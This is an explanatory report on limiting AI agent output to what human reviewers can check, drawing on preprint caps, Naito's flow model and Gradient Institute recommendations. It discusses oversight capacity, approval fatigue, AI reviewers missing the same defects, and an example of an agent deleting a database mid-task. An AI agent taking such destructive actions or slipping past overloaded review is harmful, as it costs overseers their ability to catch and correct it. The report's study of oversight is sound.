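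Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 new papers in October, the first month of the cap, which is 4% more than in September. Submissions had been growing by about 3% a month over the previous two years, so there is no sign of a slowdown, though one month is too short for a firm judgement. A limit on each person does not limit the total if more people submit, since 21,000 people with two papers each would produce 42,000. The limit also applies only to whoever submits the paper, and the blogger telescoper (2026) expected co-authors in large collaborations to take turns submitting.

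SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). This was more like a ground stop, meant to relieve the moderators and give SocArXiv time to write a policy.

Inside companies, approval rules often apply to each agent separately. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 working agent systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Stopping this often limits how far one agent can go wrong, but reviewers' load still grows with the number of agents. If each step takes 30 seconds, ten agents that stop for review after every ten steps produce 120 requests an hour, more than the 84 that one person could handle by the earlier estimate.

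Other caps protect computers rather than reviewers. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes how developers can set a maximum running time for an agent workflow and a time after which it stops running. The system also limits how fast agents can post comments or open pull requests. Such a cap could protect reviewers too, but only if someone set it according to how much they can review.

### Proposals to base the limit on review capacity

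The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, makes the proposal closest to flow management in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government. The report recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, level of risk and period, but does not suggest a number. When the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow agents down, pause the low-priority ones or add reviewers. The report also lists warning signs to track, including the age of the queue, approvals per hour and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

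Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes a cap for institutions such as patent offices and courts, where anyone may submit work and a mistake can do serious harm. The condition is simple:

number of submissions × review time for each ≤ reviewers' available time

Naito shows that if the work needing review grows by a percentage each year and review capacity grows by a fixed amount, overload is certain. If the work grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years, assuming capacity then stays level. If output grew eightfold in two years, as it did for the typical Anthropic engineer, doubling review capacity would delay overload by about eight months.

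In Naito's simulations, a combination of limits delays overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. The size of the delay depends on assumed values, and the advantage disappears in most cases if submitters learn within about six years to get around the part of the scheme that measures size. The results also apply less directly to a company, which can decide how many agents to run.

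Naito compares the cap with road signals, electricity grids and hospitals, and *Speed limits, GenAI coding agents and Autobahns* (2026) argues that developers should choose a safe speed for their agents as drivers do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses air traffic control as an example of human oversight, but the example concerns the controllers' own work. Nobody appears to have proposed in print that companies limit AI agents the way flow managers limit traffic into a sector.

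### Harm before review

Agents are easier to hold back than aircraft. A waiting task uses no fuel, and most agents can stop halfway without danger, so a company can keep a wider safety margin than an air navigation provider can. Delay still matters when a task is urgent, such as repairing a security flaw, so some work would need priority.

But holding finished work for review does not prevent harm an agent does while producing it. An agent can delete a database while preparing a pull request. The usual safeguard is to hold each action until a person approves it, but frequent requests can cause lapses of attention, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls "approval fatigue".

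Reid and colleagues would therefore let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and have people review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have serious effects. If agents take 200 actions a day and 10 are irreversible, checking all 200 for 30 seconds each takes 100 minutes, while checking just the 10 for 3 minutes each takes 30. The saving depends on sorting the actions correctly, which is difficult because a dangerous action can look routine. Reid and colleagues also want reviewers to have the authority to stop agents and undo their actions.

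### Unequal items and larger ones

Under a limit of 10 items a day, a corrected spelling mistake counts as much as a change to a payment system. A company could weight items by risk instead. If a low-risk item counts as one unit and a high-risk item as six, a reviewer with 20 units a day could take 20 low-risk items, or three high-risk items and two low-risk ones. The weights have the same weakness as complexity scores for traffic, because someone has to estimate them before the work reaches the reviewer.

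A limit on the number of items also gives people a reason to make each one larger. If a reviewer takes 10 items a day at 30 minutes each, the work takes 5 hours. If agents pack more into each item and the time rises to 45 minutes, the same 10 items take 7.5 hours. In an example Naito gives from patents, applicants made fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection after the European Patent Office began charging more in 2008 for applications with many claims.

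A limit on size has the opposite effect, because people can split one piece of work into several. arXiv has complained about researchers who turn one study into several papers. A company therefore needs to limit both number and size.

Naito's answer is a score based on things a computer can count, such as pages and references. Each count is divided by the median from an earlier period, any result below 1 becomes 1, and the results are multiplied together. Applied to code, a pull request with three times the usual number of lines and twice the usual number of files would score 6. A count below the median would not lower the score, so an agent could not make up for an enormous change by touching few files. The score measures the effort of reviewing a change but not how dangerous the change is, and nobody has yet tested such a score against actual review times.

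The safest limit is on reviewers' time. If reviewers work 100 hours a week and stop, a large item uses more of those hours and fewer items get through. Then an error in the score cannot overload the reviewers, although the queue can still grow.

### Who sets the number

A company gains by raising its own limit. Raising it from 12 pull requests per reviewer each week to 15 increases output by 25% immediately, while a missed defect may appear months later and harm customers instead of the company. European air navigation providers can face a similar temptation with declared capacity. A company that keeps a low limit may also lose business to a competitor with a higher one.

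A limit can rise without anyone deciding to raise it. *Velocity Imbalance*, a guide for software teams, includes a script that caps unreviewed code at three times the team's recent daily total of code added and removed. A team that stops reviewing carefully adds code faster, so its cap goes up.

People who do not benefit from higher output could set the limit instead. Within a company, a safety team might set it and need the reviewers' agreement to raise it, just as raising a sector's alert value in the United States requires the controllers' agreement. Naito would set the limit below the workload at which errors start to rise and check it regularly by planting errors for reviewers to find. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing what reviewers catch under a normal load with what they catch when they have enough time.

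An outside regulator would be more independent but would depend on the company's data. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. Naito points out that such rules specify what reviewers must do but not how their capacity should keep up with the volume of work.

### Raising capacity with automated review

Many developers would rather speed up review than hold agents back. *backpressure is all you need* argues that automated tests, performance measurements and reviewing agents should replace people as the default brake on agents, sending bad work back before a person sees it. Latent Space's *pr not welcome* describes projects where a team of agents reproduces a reported bug, fixes it and reviews the fix, and a person only decides whether to merge it. Avasthi (2026) similarly objects that under arXiv's limit, moderators' time now determines how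 much science enters the record.

When agents' output grows quickly, automating checks is a better way to keep up than hiring reviewers. If output doubles every year and the number of reviewers stays the same, the share of work that needs a person has to halve every year, say from 40% to 20% and then 10%. Automated checks could make that possible, but only if they can be trusted with all the work that reviewers no longer see.

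The best result for automation comes from Anthropic's experiment, in which an automated check stopped far more of the planted commands than people did, but those commands were clearly dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tested an AI screen on 125 mostly difficult agent actions and found that it could not safely decide on them without a person.

A system's accuracy alone doesn't show how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's. A reviewer who can check 12 items a week could therefore support a total weekly output of about 31 items from the first system or 41 from the second.

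Reid and colleagues warn that an AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Suppose one AI reviewer misses 20% of defects and a second misses 30%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 6%, but if the second misses everything the first does, 20% still get through. Two reviewers built on the same model are more likely to miss the same defects.

Automated tests are strongest where a computer can establish that a result is correct, and much weaker at establishing whether the agent built the right thing. People do not reliably catch what the tests miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in its work but missed defects that caused no visible error, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

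More accurate review may still miss more errors if output grows faster than accuracy improves. In one of Naito's examples, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the error rate. The agency then approves 50% more harmful applications than before (3 × ½ = 1.5). To prevent this increase, it would have to cut the error rate to a third of its original level or take in fewer applications.
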